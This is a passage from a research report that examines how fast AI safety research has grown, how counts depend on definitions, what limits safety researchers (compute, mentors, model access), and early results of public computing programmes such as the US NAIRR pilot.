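| 2020 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

Safety's share of papers grew even though other research was also growing. Between 2023 and 2025, the annual number of safety papers rose by 643 and the number of other papers by 4,987.

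*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) reports a similar count for 69,290 papers from ten conferences, including the same three. Safety's share was 0.5 per cent in 2020, 1.5 per cent in 2023, 4.0 per cent in 2024 and 6.4 per cent in 2025, each within 0.3 percentage points of the figure in the table. This agreement is limited evidence that the counts are accurate, because both used DeepSeek models to sort papers into almost the same four classes from titles and abstracts alone. If abstracts mislead a DeepSeek model about what a paper is for, both counts probably contain the error.

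The method's first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics, and its second dropped those in which the topic was only a side note. Silva tested the method by having Gemma, a model from a different family, repeat both passes on samples. The two models agreed on 98 per cent of papers in the first pass and 85 per cent in the second. Most papers survive the second pass, so much of that 85 per cent agreement would occur by chance. The second pass scored only 0.46 for agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One of the study's authors then judged the disagreements and mostly sided with the original model on the second pass. Nobody checked papers on which the two models agreed, so mistakes they shared would remain.

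The strict second pass also makes safety appear to have grown faster. Silva reports that it lowered safety's share by about 1.5 to 2 percentage points in every year. Adding 1.5 points back gives roughly 2 per cent in 2020 and 8 per cent in 2025, a fourfold rise, whereas the stricter count shows a thirteenfold one. Safety's share rises on either count, as Silva says, but the multiple depends heavily on how many borderline papers a count includes in the early years.

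### How definitions change the total

Other researchers define safety more broadly. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences. They kept those containing at least one of 216 safety or ethics keywords and used a language model to check that each belonged. Of the remaining papers, 2,874 matched only safety keywords.

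Silva looked up 1,882 of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers and found that the newer study's first pass had classed only 27 per cent of them as safety, with 31 per cent under reliability, 32 per cent under general machine learning and the rest under ethics. The two studies agreed on 81 per cent of ethics papers, so the disagreement is specific to safety. Roytburg and Miller follow an older research agenda that includes making any model robust to unusual inputs. They could count a paper on making an image classifier work with blurred photographs as safety research, while Silva would class it as reliability. Some of the other papers used safety words in a different sense.

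The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, deliberately defines AI safety research broadly, as research on making AI systems do their job in real conditions with few harmful side effects. This includes robustness, explainability, bias and much work on how people interact with AI. ETO developed a classifier from sample articles its staff had labelled by hand, then ran it on English-language AI articles of every kind. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, about 2 per cent of AI research.

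ETO has since published tables for 2019 to 2024, which list 11,829 safety articles with American authors. That is 21 per cent of the total, so there must be about 56,000 safety articles in total. The equivalent figures for all AI research imply about 1.85 million articles, which would put safety at 3 per cent. The change from 2 to 3 per cent may not be real growth, because ETO revised its database in between.

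*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers only generative AI papers from five large companies and six American universities. Its definition of safety and reliability includes bias, privacy, policy and tests of ordinary performance.

| Count | Papers covered | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | 2,328 | 4.2% |
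| Silva | Ten conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,182 | 3.1% |
| Roytburg and Miller | Twelve conferences, 2020–2025 | 2,874 | 2.8% |
| ETO | English-language AI articles, 2019–2024 | about 56,000 | about 3% |
| Strauss and colleagues | Generative AI papers from 11 institutions, 2020–March 2025 | 1,178 | 12% |

The first four shares are close together largely by accident. ETO's definition of safety is much broader than Silva's, but so is its definition of AI research. For example, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* says about a tenth of the AI articles it covers apply AI to medicine.

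Safety research also grew much more slowly under ETO's broad definition. From 2019 to 2024, safety articles with American authors increased by 66 per cent and those with Chinese authors by 365 per cent, while all AI articles from the two countries increased by 35 and 119 per cent respectively. Safety's share of AI research therefore rose by about a quarter in the United States and roughly doubled in China. Over the same years, safety's share of papers at the three machine-learning conferences rose about twelvefold. The boom seems to be mainly in research on the safety of language models, while older work on reliability has grown at closer to the pace of AI research in general.

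A government that wants to reserve computing time for safety would have to choose between the broad and narrow definitions. It could fill a programme with ordinary reliability research under the broad one, but the narrow one leaves out harms that many people consider urgent. None of the 2,182 safety papers in Silva's count names Black communities in its abstract, and only 11 per cent mention any harm to people or social groups. That is partly because the definition puts most work on social bias in the ethics class. Silva argues that the definition itself is the problem, because AI companies and governments now use it to decide which risks require action.

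### What the papers study

Interpretability is the largest subfield in the 2026 classification, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its initial training, has 457. Another 298 papers concern adversarial robustness, or resistance to inputs designed to fool a model, and 286 concern red-teaming, or attacking a model to find its faults. These four subfields make up 73 per cent of the safety papers.

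Some of the work that most interests governments hardly appears in the conference counts. Only 55 papers evaluate dangerous capabilities, nine are about control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause harm), and three are about biological risks. AI companies, government institutes and charities publish much of this work as reports, preprints or blog posts, which the counts leave out. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) similarly warns that its review of 383 mostly peer-reviewed papers excluded online forums where some safety researchers hold their main discussions. A public programme that paid for evaluations could therefore succeed without adding many conference papers.

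The two counts differ on which subfield was largest in the early years. In the 2026 classification, it was adversarial robustness from 2020 to 2022. In Silva's count, work on understanding models made up 56 per cent of safety papers in 2020, falling to 33 per cent by 2025. Both counts contain so few papers from 2020 (26 and 34) that reclassifying a handful could reverse the order, and Silva's definition excludes robustness research on narrow image models. The figures for the recent mix of subfields are more reliable.

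Silva also found that about 38 per cent of the safety papers examined a model's internal workings, 21 per cent designed attacks, and 1 per cent studied people. A hosted service like the National Deep Inference Fabric would therefore suit more than a third of the field. But those researchers may not lack access to models, since all of them managed to publish.

In a count of papers, a small variation on a known attack counts as much as a method that every developer adopts. The usual correction is to count citations, and ETO found that safety articles averaged 28 citations, compared with 16 for all AI articles. But a safety paper can attract citations because it helps people build better products. Training on human preferences began partly as a way to make models do what people want, and companies now use it to turn language models into commercial assistants. One keyword search found 25 preprints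 on such methods in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. About a fifth of the safety papers at the three conferences are on alignment training, so some of the growth in safety papers is probably also growth in capabilities research.

### Who wrote the papers and who paid

The safety papers in the 2026 classification were also searched for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. Of the 999 papers from 2026, 954 could be retrieved, and 150 of those (16 per cent) had a link, compared with 5 out of 9 in 2019. Organisations devoted to safety publish more every year, but most of the growth in safety papers has come from people outside them.

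Estimates of staff numbers support the same conclusion. Dedicated organisations employed roughly 300 full-time technical safety researchers in 2022 and 600 in 2025, while the number of safety papers at the three conferences rose fifteenfold, from 48 to 744. Even if the staff estimates are far off, researchers outside these organisations must have written most of the additional papers.

Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, was long the field's largest philanthropic funder. It appears in the acknowledgements of 120 safety papers across all years, about 5 per cent of those searched. The next philanthropic funder on the list appears in 10. Most researchers who write safety papers therefore seem to have taken up the subject without a grant from a funder dedicated to it. This is encouraging evidence for a government that researchers will move into safety without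 the large premiums that Myers's study of biomedical grants implies.

They may still have done so with public money. The list consisted mainly of organisations known for safety work, so a professor with an ordinary government grant for machine learning could appear to have no link. The search also covered only the first page and the start of the acknowledgements, and its makers estimate that it missed about a tenth of the links to organisations. Correcting for that would raise the 2026 figure to only about 17 per cent, so the choice of names on the list matters far more.

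The safety list could miss much of the public support for safety papers. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 papers from across the sciences that cite large AI models. Of these, 37 per cent credited only public funders, 12 per cent credited both public and private funders, and 3 per cent credited only private ones. The other 48 per cent named no funder that could be classified, mostly because they had no funding statement. If safety papers follow the same pattern, about 470 of the 954 from 2026 would credit a public funder, three times as many as had a link to the safety list. This is a rough guide, since the sample extends far beyond machine learning and the study counts universities as public funders.

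Most of that money would have gone to research in general rather than to safety. A scientist with a general grant who decides to study deception in language models is using public money, but the funder hasn't steered the choice. The counts can't separate such cases from those in which a government grant or computer drew the scientist to safety research.

The type of support may matter as well as its source. Trišović and Sivaloganathan found that authors who credited hardware or supercomputer time were more likely to have modified a model and to have used open-weight models. Cloud credits from companies were associated with the use of closed models, which researchers can reach only through the company's interface. Interpretability research usually requires open weights, so public machines may suit it better than commercial credits. But researchers who already planned to modify an open model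 had more reason to ask for supercomputer time, which could produce the same pattern.

Companies' own research is harder to count. Strauss and colleagues found 795 safety papers with authors from six universities and 383 with authors from five companies. When each paper is divided among its authors' institutions, safety made up about one in eight of the universities' generative AI papers and one in six of the companies'. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for their safety work than any of the universities.

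Large technology companies also fund academics, but this does not seem to explain the boom. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) examined about 49,800 AI papers and found that work funded by these companies was becoming less common at top conferences, even as its influence on citations grew. That study relies on acknowledgements too, and its method for matching funders makes some errors.

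Companies may be publishing less of what they find. Strauss and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, possibly because the company was keeping results from competitors. Counts for several universities also fell, even though the leading conferences were accepting many more papers, so gaps in the database may explain part of the drop. Companies have a strong commercial reason to keep methods for building better models secret. If they hide more capabilities research than safety research, safety's share of all AI research is lower than the 8.3 per cent at the conferences. They may also hide safety findings that would embarrass them, which would have the opposite effect.

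### Why the field grew

Safety papers at the three conferences rose most sharply between 2023 and 2024, from 101 to 370. OpenAI had released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. A researcher who turned to safety in response would have needed several months to produce a paper and several more to get it through review, so 2024 is roughly when one would expect a jump. ChatGPT made the faults of language models widely visible and gave researchers a product to attack, explain and correct. It gave many scientists a reason to change topic at the same time, as COVID-19 did for biologists.

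Meta released its first Llama models, which were open-weight, in February 2023 and a version with a more permissive licence that July. Academics could then examine and retrain fairly capable language models without building their own. This probably made a great deal of interpretability and alignment work possible, but annual paper counts can't separate the effect of these models from that of ChatGPT, which was released only months earlier.

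Part of the increase follows the growth of language-model research. According to ETO, articles on large language models increased by 886 per cent, or about tenfold, from 2019 to 2024. Safety papers at the three conferences increased about fortyfold over those years, though from only nine papers. Many scientists who were moving to language models anyway would have found a safety question among the obvious things to study.

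By one tally, Open Philanthropy's annual spending on technical safety fell from a peak of about $82 million in 2021 to about $28 million in 2024, so the number of papers rose fastest after the grants had shrunk. But grants can take years to produce papers, especially when they pay for students or new organisations. They can also influence people who never receive them, as the Census data centres influenced economists who never used the confidential records. Many of the 804 papers from 2026 with no link to the list may use methods that funded groups developed. Philanthropy probably helped to create a field that others could join, even if it doesn't explain why they joined when they did.

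The new public computing programmes came too late to explain the jump. The NAIRR Pilot began in late January 2024, after that year's ICLR submission deadline and about a week before ICML's. Older public supercomputers were available, but Bianchini and colleagues found that few AI papers acknowledged one. The new programmes could have contributed to the growth in 2025 and 2026, though the share was already rising quickly by then.

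Some of the growth may also be relabelling, which auditors found in about a fifth of the US government's nanotechnology safety projects. Silva found that ethics stayed between 5 and 7 per cent of accepted papers throughout, so researchers do not seem to have relabelled much ethics research as safety. Relabelling of general machine learning would be harder to detect, because a paper on making a chatbot follow instructions could be presented as alignment research with a few changes to its abstract.

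Conference reviewers may also have become more willing to accept safety papers, which would raise the count without any increase in research. That can't be the whole explanation, because safety preprints, which don't need reviewers' approval, rose from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025 in a keyword search that counted each preprint once.

Almost any new programme would look successful when safety papers are increasing so fast for other reasons. Safety papers at the three conferences doubled between 2024 and 2025, so an official who launched a programme in 2024 could have reported a doubling a year later even if nobody had used it. Comparing subfields would be more informative. Suppose a government opened a model-inspection service at some universities before others. If the service worked, interpretability papers should increase relative to red-teaming papers at the universities that had it, and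 by more than at the others. Aldighieri and Malpassi used this comparison for the first campus computers, and it would remove the effects of ChatGPT and of any general enthusiasm for safety.

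## Surveys of what AI safety researchers lack

AI safety research grew quickly before the new public computing programmes could have helped much, so a lack of free compute evidently didn't prevent all such work. It may still have kept some people out of the field, or kept others from running their most useful experiments. Whether more GPU time would produce more safety research depends on what safety researchers lack. Instead of compute, they could be short of experienced colleagues, mentors, engineering help or access to companies' closed models. Surveys of safety researchers are few and small, so some of the best evidence comes from AI researchers in general.

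### What AI researchers say limits them

The largest survey on this question took place in 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University got answers from more than 500 AI researchers in the US. *Resource Democratization* (Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, 2024) reports that 90 per cent rated specialised knowledge, talent or skills as very or extremely important to their most significant recent project. Only 52 per cent said the same of large amounts of compute.

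These ratings don't show what researchers lack, because a researcher can consider talent essential and already have plenty of it. The survey came closer to showing this when it asked what researchers would spend money on first if their project's budget doubled. 52 per cent chose hiring people and about a fifth chose compute. Researchers had also rejected or abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute. Even so, 76 per cent had at least sometimes revised a project in the previous two years because they had too little compute.

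These answers may understate the need for compute today. In 2022, 59 per cent of respondents strongly agreed that compute had driven the past decade's progress in AI, but only 40 per cent expected it to drive the next decade's. Allen and Taufer (2026) report in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* that the compute used to train notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months.

Allen and Taufer also cite a 2024 survey in which a typical academic AI researcher could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85 per cent had no budget for renting cloud computers. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) reports, probably from the same survey, that 66 per cent of scientists rated their satisfaction with their computing at three out of five or lower, and 10 per cent had state-of-the-art hardware. These figures show that academics want more compute, but not whether they want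 it more than another colleague or a longer grant. CSET found that most academics did not see compute as a major reason to leave for industry, which weakens Davies and Vipra's argument that the compute gap draws researchers out of universities.

### Low use and suppressed need

Most published research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT, uses little hardware. In *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined 5,889 foundation model papers accepted by eight leading conferences between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs. Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors, whose projects took a median of 123 days.

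Running four GPUs continuously for 123 days would take about 11,800 GPU-hours. That would cost about $30,000 at $2.50 per GPU-hour, the price *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) assumes for an Nvidia H100. Many projects probably cost much less, because chips sit idle between experiments and older chips are cheaper. One interviewee in *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey and interview study of safety and ethics researchers, put the cost of computational work at less than $1,000 a paper.

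Only papers on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, used significantly more GPUs than the rest. Papers on security had a lower median GPU count, but the difference was not statistically significant. Papers on explainable AI, the category closest to interpretability, also showed no significant difference in GPU use.

These comparisons can't rule out a real difference. Only 16.5 per cent of papers gave a GPU count, and about 8 per cent of all papers belonged to the four smallest subject categories, which include security and explainable AI. If those categories disclosed at the average rate, roughly 80 papers across all four gave a count. Published counts also tend to be too low. Hao and colleagues could compare 140 papers with their authors' survey answers, and in 46 per cent of cases the authors had used more GPUs than the paper reported. Some had not counted the GPUs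 used for experiments they left out of the paper.

Even accurate figures would measure only how much computing researchers use, and those who use little may need little or be unable to afford more. For example, two researchers might each use four GPUs. One studies how a chatbot responds to requests worded in different ways and doesn't need more. The other wanted to train twenty models from scratch to see when deceptive behaviour appears, but couldn't afford it and adjusted one small existing model instead. Their usage figures would be the same, but free computing time would change only the second researcher's work.

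There is good evidence that some need is suppressed in this way. *Envisioning National Resources for Artificial Intelligence Research* (Gil and Jha, 2024) summarises a National Science Foundation workshop at which researchers described fitting their research agendas to the machines they could get. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) found that purely academic teams had become rarer in the topics that need the most compute. In the CSET survey, the academics who already used the most compute were more worried about future shortages than any other group. This may be only because they chose fields that need a lot of it. But researchers who gave up on such fields years ago would have less reason to worry, and a survey would record them as satisfied.

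However, much of the low use probably reflects low need. Gil and Jha report that most academic AI projects need only a small or medium amount of compute. One respondent to the CSET survey deliberately chose projects that a lack of resources wouldn't block, and said there were "several lifetimes worth" of them. If those projects are as valuable as the ones they passed over, the shortage does little harm.

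Hao and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the GPUs used for a paper and its citations, although total computing speed correlated more strongly. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title for papers on language processing. However, citations are a poor guide to whether small projects can replace large ones in safety research, because a well-cited study of a small model may provide no evidence about a fault that appears only in large models.

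### Mentors, engineers and time

Plenty of people want to join the AI safety field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published evidence on hiring, projects that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026. That is three to four times the roughly 600 technical researchers that dedicated safety organisations employed in 2025. Many of the fellowships accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants.

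AI safety research lacks people who can supervise junior researchers. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees said that each senior researcher could mentor only a few juniors before quality suffered, even when there was money to hire more. Organisations therefore preferred candidates who needed almost no supervision, which made it hard for newcomers to gain experience.

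These interviews were about hiring, so they were unlikely to identify compute as the main shortage. MATS also has an interest in arguing for training more people, but its conclusion partly goes against that interest, since a field that can't absorb its junior researchers has less need for a programme that trains them. The review of hiring evidence reaches the same conclusion, although it relies partly on the MATS interviews and warns that many other sources are outdated or unreliable.

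More compute could still help a field that is short of mentors, because its senior researchers could each run more experiments. AI agents may strengthen this effect. The organisations that MATS interviewed expected agents to take over much of the routine technical work within two to five years, and said that experienced engineers already used them far better than juniors did. If one senior researcher can direct many agents, each running experiments, the field may become shorter of GPUs than of junior staff. A survey from 2022, or even 2025, would not show such a change.

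Engineering help is scarce in universities. Gil and Jha describe graduate students who replace their group's failed machines and update its software when they could be doing research. National supercomputers would spare them this work, but many groups avoid these machines because they take effort to learn and queued jobs may not run before a conference deadline. A programme that offers only GPU-hours may therefore attract the groups that already have engineers.

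Researchers also need time to apply for resources and permission to use them. Allen and Taufer point out that staff at universities with little administrative support must prepare proposals and manage awards themselves. *After the Award* (2026) notes that a university might not approve a service for a particular group or for the data the group needs. An agency would count the credits as awarded even if nobody could use them. The study examined the published terms of ten access programmes, so it cannot show how often this happens.

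### Alignment

Much alignment research adjusts the behaviour of a model that someone else has already trained, which universities can usually do. The main exceptions are experiments that involve pretraining several models, like that of Tice and colleagues. Hao and colleagues found significantly higher GPU use only at the pretraining stage. A researcher with four GPUs can't easily pretrain several models, so compute probably is the binding constraint on this kind of work.

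For the rest of alignment, researchers more often mention people and ideas. Prolific's *What AI practitioners told us about the real bottleneck in AI development* reports what practitioners called the biggest bottleneck in safety and alignment work. Thirty per cent named problems with human feedback, meaning the judgments people give on a model's answers, while 24 per cent named evaluation, 22 per cent gaps in theory and 15 per cent compute. Prolific sells access to people who give such feedback, so the top result deserves suspicion, but the company had less reason to favour theory over compute.

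O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked specialists to rate 105 areas of safety and security research on their importance and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant progress. The oversight and monitoring of AI agents, which overlaps with alignment, scored 4.67 out of 5 for importance and 4.22 for progress. These scores suggest that more money could help, but they don't show whether researchers should spend it on salaries or GPUs. The evidence is also thin, because only 53 of the 515 people invited took part and nine of them rated this area, though no other area in the top five had as many ratings.

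Researchers outside the leading AI companies can't do some kinds of alignment work, whatever their budget. Companies have to make a model safer without making it worse at coding, following instructions or getting facts right. MATS reports that outsiders can't study how to do this, because it means changing production systems and balancing many competing demands at once. Public compute could help outsiders invent a method and test it on an open-weight model, but the developer would still have to find out whether it works in a product.

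### Interpretability

Interpretability researchers have long studied models far weaker than the best available. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the National Deep Inference Fabric, measured this gap in 184 interpretability papers. It compared the largest open-weight model in each paper by its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which random guessing scores about 25 per cent. Of the papers since February 2023, when Meta released its first Llama models, 60.6 per cent still studied models that scored below 40 per cent.

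A large model's parameters usually take two bytes of memory each, so a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte just to load. That would take 14 GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the researcher would have to write code that works across all of them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a laboratory with high-end GPUs at about 70 billion parameters. Beyond that, the engineering becomes much harder and more expensive.

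Hardware can't be the whole explanation, because researchers could have studied much better models on the machines they had. By September 2023 Mistral 7B, an open-weight model small enough to run on one good consumer graphics card, scored about 60 per cent on MMLU. Some of the papers since February 2023 must have been under way before such models existed. Others probably used older models because existing software and findings covered them, or because small models are easier to understand completely.

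More recent reviews suggest that the gap has not closed. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) notes that much research still uses small models and simplified tasks, but also blames the field's incentives and methods. At a 2025 workshop on making interpretability useful, 21.8 per cent of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for offering too little that anyone could act on. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that researchers have no agreed measure of a good explanation and no easy way to check whether one is true, problems that a larger allocation would not solve.

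The same review explains why compute matters more as models grow. Researchers often look for the parts of a model that produce a behaviour by patching, which means replacing one part's activity with its activity from a different run and checking whether the output changes. A thorough search repeats this for every part. If a larger model has ten times as many parts and each run takes ten times as much compute, the search takes a hundred times as much. *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that experiments on the largest open models are too expensive for most academic laboratories, and that nearly all of these methods cannot be used on companies' closed models.

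The closest recent measurements of the gap cover studies of how models behave, not how they work inside. *Frontier Lag* (2026) covers 18,574 papers that evaluate language models, mostly for practical uses. The median paper's models scored 10.45 points below the best model of the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Among the 746 papers that stated when they ran their tests and used a model with a score, the gap was 3.52 points. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that in comparative studies of language models, the median age of the models when the studies were published rose from 246 days in 2023 to 531 days in 2026.

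Researchers can do most of these studies through a company's interface, without their own GPUs, yet they still test outdated models. Slow publication and old habits can therefore produce a large gap on their own, and they probably explain some of the gap in interpretability too. A hosted service could help with compute and engineering, but it wouldn't give reviewers a better way to judge the results.

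Experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues rated work on understanding models deeply as highly important but unlikely to make significant progress with $10 million over two years. O'Brien and colleagues infer that this work needs a larger programme lasting several years, but a lack of good ideas in the field would explain the ratings equally well.

### Evaluation

The case for compute as the constraint is strongest in evaluation, where costs have risen sharply. Researchers learned to cut the cost of older tests, which consisted of fixed questions, by a factor of 100 to 200 by asking only the most informative ones. Companies now sell agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks in many steps. According to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck*, similar shortcuts cut the cost of testing agents by a factor of only 2 to 3.5. One public comparison of nine models on nine sets of tasks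 cost about $40,000.

That sum paid for one attempt at each task, which is often not enough. In one test, agents that succeeded 60 per cent of the time on a single attempt succeeded on eight attempts in a row only 25 per cent of the time. Running the whole comparison eight times would cost about $320,000. Budgets now limit academics and government institutes more than technical skill does.

Yet GPU time would cover only a small part of the cost of some of these tests. PaperBench, which asks an agent to reproduce 20 research papers, costs about $9,500 a run. About $8,000 of this pays for access to the tested model through its developer's API, and $1,320 pays for a second model that grades the work. The GPUs cost about $360, or 4 per cent of the total. To pay for such tests, a government would need to buy API credits from the companies or encourage evaluators to test open-weight models that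 can run on public machines.

Evaluators can also waste a lot of money. In one test of web browsing, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40 per cent of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42 per cent. Different groups often pay for the same test because nobody has published the detailed results in a reusable form. Sharing those results could save evaluators much of the money that a public programme might otherwise provide.

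Testing AI for danger can be expensive for reasons other than computing. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes a testing company whose client asked for a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. Each flaw would cost $50,000 to $100,000 on the market where hackers and governments buy them.

People who test unreleased models are limited more by access than by money. Testers told Axios that they sometimes got days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, and that they shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the testing organisation METR, said that deadlines are short, access is limited and tests are expensive because outside testing is voluntary for the companies. Testers therefore have to stay on good terms with the companies they are judging.

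*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) also reports that outside evaluators typically get limited access, information and time. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that developers sometimes update a model during a test, or substitute a weaker version when their systems are busy, without telling the evaluator. Public compute would not prevent this. Most of the people who describe these obstacles would benefit from more access, but the companies' own documents also suggest that outsiders play a small part in evaluations. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counted 519 evaluations in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish about their models, and found that the developers had done 68 per cent of them internally.

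An evaluator's independence depends on how much infrastructure there is and who controls it. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) studied twelve evaluation projects concerned with Africa, along with three joint tests that government AI safety institutes ran in 2024 and 2025. For each project, they asked who decided what to test and how, and who controlled the compute, data, money and model access. They then judged whether the African participants could choose what to test, publish freely and repeat the work.

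Four African-led teams designed their own tests but did not control the infrastructure, and all reached only partial independence. Three relied on outside providers, and the fourth used free cloud credits. Two other teams, in Uganda and South Africa, controlled both the design and the infrastructure and reached high independence. Neither needed a large machine. The Ugandan team, Sunbird AI, used about 20 GPU-hours for one study, which would cost about $50 at the price given earlier.

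The joint government tests followed a similar pattern. In July 2025 Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but the institute leading the exercise ran and scored them with its own tools. Automatic scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The Kenyans were well placed to notice the errors in Kiswahili but had little control over the scoring. Canada also has no documented model runs in any of the three tests, so national income alone doesn't explain how the work was divided. The published records don't show whether either country wanted a larger role.

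Adan and colleagues acknowledge that part of this result follows from their definitions, because they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. Twelve projects are also too few for statistical conclusions, but the individual cases are still informative about hardware. One study of fetal ultrasound scans from five African countries ran on a single consumer GPU, yet African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor analysed the results. They lacked expertise, institutional support and authority.

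Adan and colleagues treat infrastructure as the evaluator's own if no provider can withdraw it during the funded period. A fixed public allocation could meet that standard, so even a small one might make evaluators more independent of AI companies. But they would gain this independence only for models they can run themselves, and would still need the developer's permission for closed models.

### Which shortage matters where

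Compute seems to limit particular AI safety experiments, mainly training models from scratch, examining the largest open-weight models and testing agents many times. Taken together, the surveys do not support treating it as the binding constraint on AI safety research as a whole. A programme that allocated compute to those experiments would be more likely to add research than one that gave every safety group a few more GPUs.

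| Area | Main constraint the evidence suggests | Where compute is likely to be binding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Senior researchers who can mentor and set directions | Training several models from scratch to compare them | Weak: small surveys, and interviews that asked mainly about hiring |
| Interpretability | Engineering help and compute together for large models; better methods for the field as a whole | Open-weight models above about 70 billion parameters | Moderate: a direct count of papers, but from 2024 |
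| Evaluation | Access to closed models on terms the developer doesn't control | Repeated tests of agents, if the evaluator can run the model on public machines | Moderate: several sources from 2026 agree, but many rely on evaluators' own accounts |

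## Results of general public computing programmes for AI

A lack of compute seems to limit only certain AI safety experiments, but the best-known public programmes offer compute to researchers on almost any topic. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) and the UK's AI Research Resource have both run long enough to have a track record, and both governments have changed what they want the computing time to achieve. The programmes therefore offer some evidence on whether researchers' topics follow official priorities.

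### How NAIRR gives out computing time

Bates's article for the National Science Foundation (NSF), *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators*, traces the programme to a 2020 law that set up a task force to design it. In January 2023 the task force suggested starting with a pilot, and that October President Biden ordered NSF to launch one within 90 days. NSF did so in January 2024, with ten other federal agencies and 25 outside partners, including companies and charities.

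The pilot mostly gives out time on machines that others already run. The first awards, in May 2024, used only government-supported systems. According to the Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024), 27 projects went to machines that NSF funds and eight to the department's own, including the Summit supercomputer. The next call added company donations such as cloud computing and access to AI models. NSF later announced a gift from the cloud company Voltage Park of one million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $2.5 million at $2.50 an hour.

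Applicants to the first call wrote at most three pages on their scientific goal, the computing they needed and their team's experience. Staff from the participating computing centres reviewed the proposals. The NAIRR Pilot told the reviewers to consider fit with the theme, readiness, the prospect of near-term progress, technical feasibility, the need for these particular machines and the team's skill in using them. Winners had about six months to finish and had to make their results public.

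These rules suited people who were already doing the research. A group new to AI safety would have to learn the literature and set up its experiments, so it would look unprepared beside a group whose code already worked. A call run this way can favour safety researchers over others, but it does little to help other researchers move into the field.

Demand exceeded supply from the start. NSF's director said reviewers had judged about 50 projects favourably but the pilot lacked the resources for all of them, according to FedScoop's *NSF, Energy announce first 35 projects to access National AI Research Resource*. An evaluator could compare the later research topics of the 35 winning teams with those of the roughly 15 that missed out, although the second group is small and some of its teams may have won time in a later round.

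The programme then grew quickly. NSF and its partners had made more than 150 awards by late 2024, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* reports more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students. Allen and Taufer report about 900 research teams and educators after two and a half years.

In September 2026 NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which will run it with the Texas Advanced Computing Center, reports an award of $35 million over five years, or $7 million a year. The award covers operations, management and coordination but not research or new infrastructure, according to GrantExec's summary of NSF's terms, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, so none of it buys GPUs. The supply of computing time will still depend on other federal budgets and on donors.

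### What the projects studied

NAIRR's website lists the title and abstract of each award, which is enough to sort them by purpose. The full list could not be obtained, so the count below covers 13 topics that the agencies and universities described in their announcements, and a later group of eight projects whose titles are public. The shares therefore do not describe all 35 first-round projects.

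The sorting rule is adapted from the Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues*, which classified NSF grants by the main aim in their titles and abstracts. Here, a project is classed as safety research if it mainly concerns alignment, interpretability or evaluation for faults and dangers. Work on privacy, data security, reliability or fake content is classed as "other trustworthy AI". Capabilities projects aim to make AI systems more able, faster or cheaper, and application projects use AI to answer questions in other fields.

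| Main aim | First round, May 2024 (13 topics) | Later partnership with IBM (8 projects) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 2 (15%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Other trustworthy AI | 4 (31%) | 1 (12.5%) |
| Capabilities | 1 (8%) | 5 (62.5%) |
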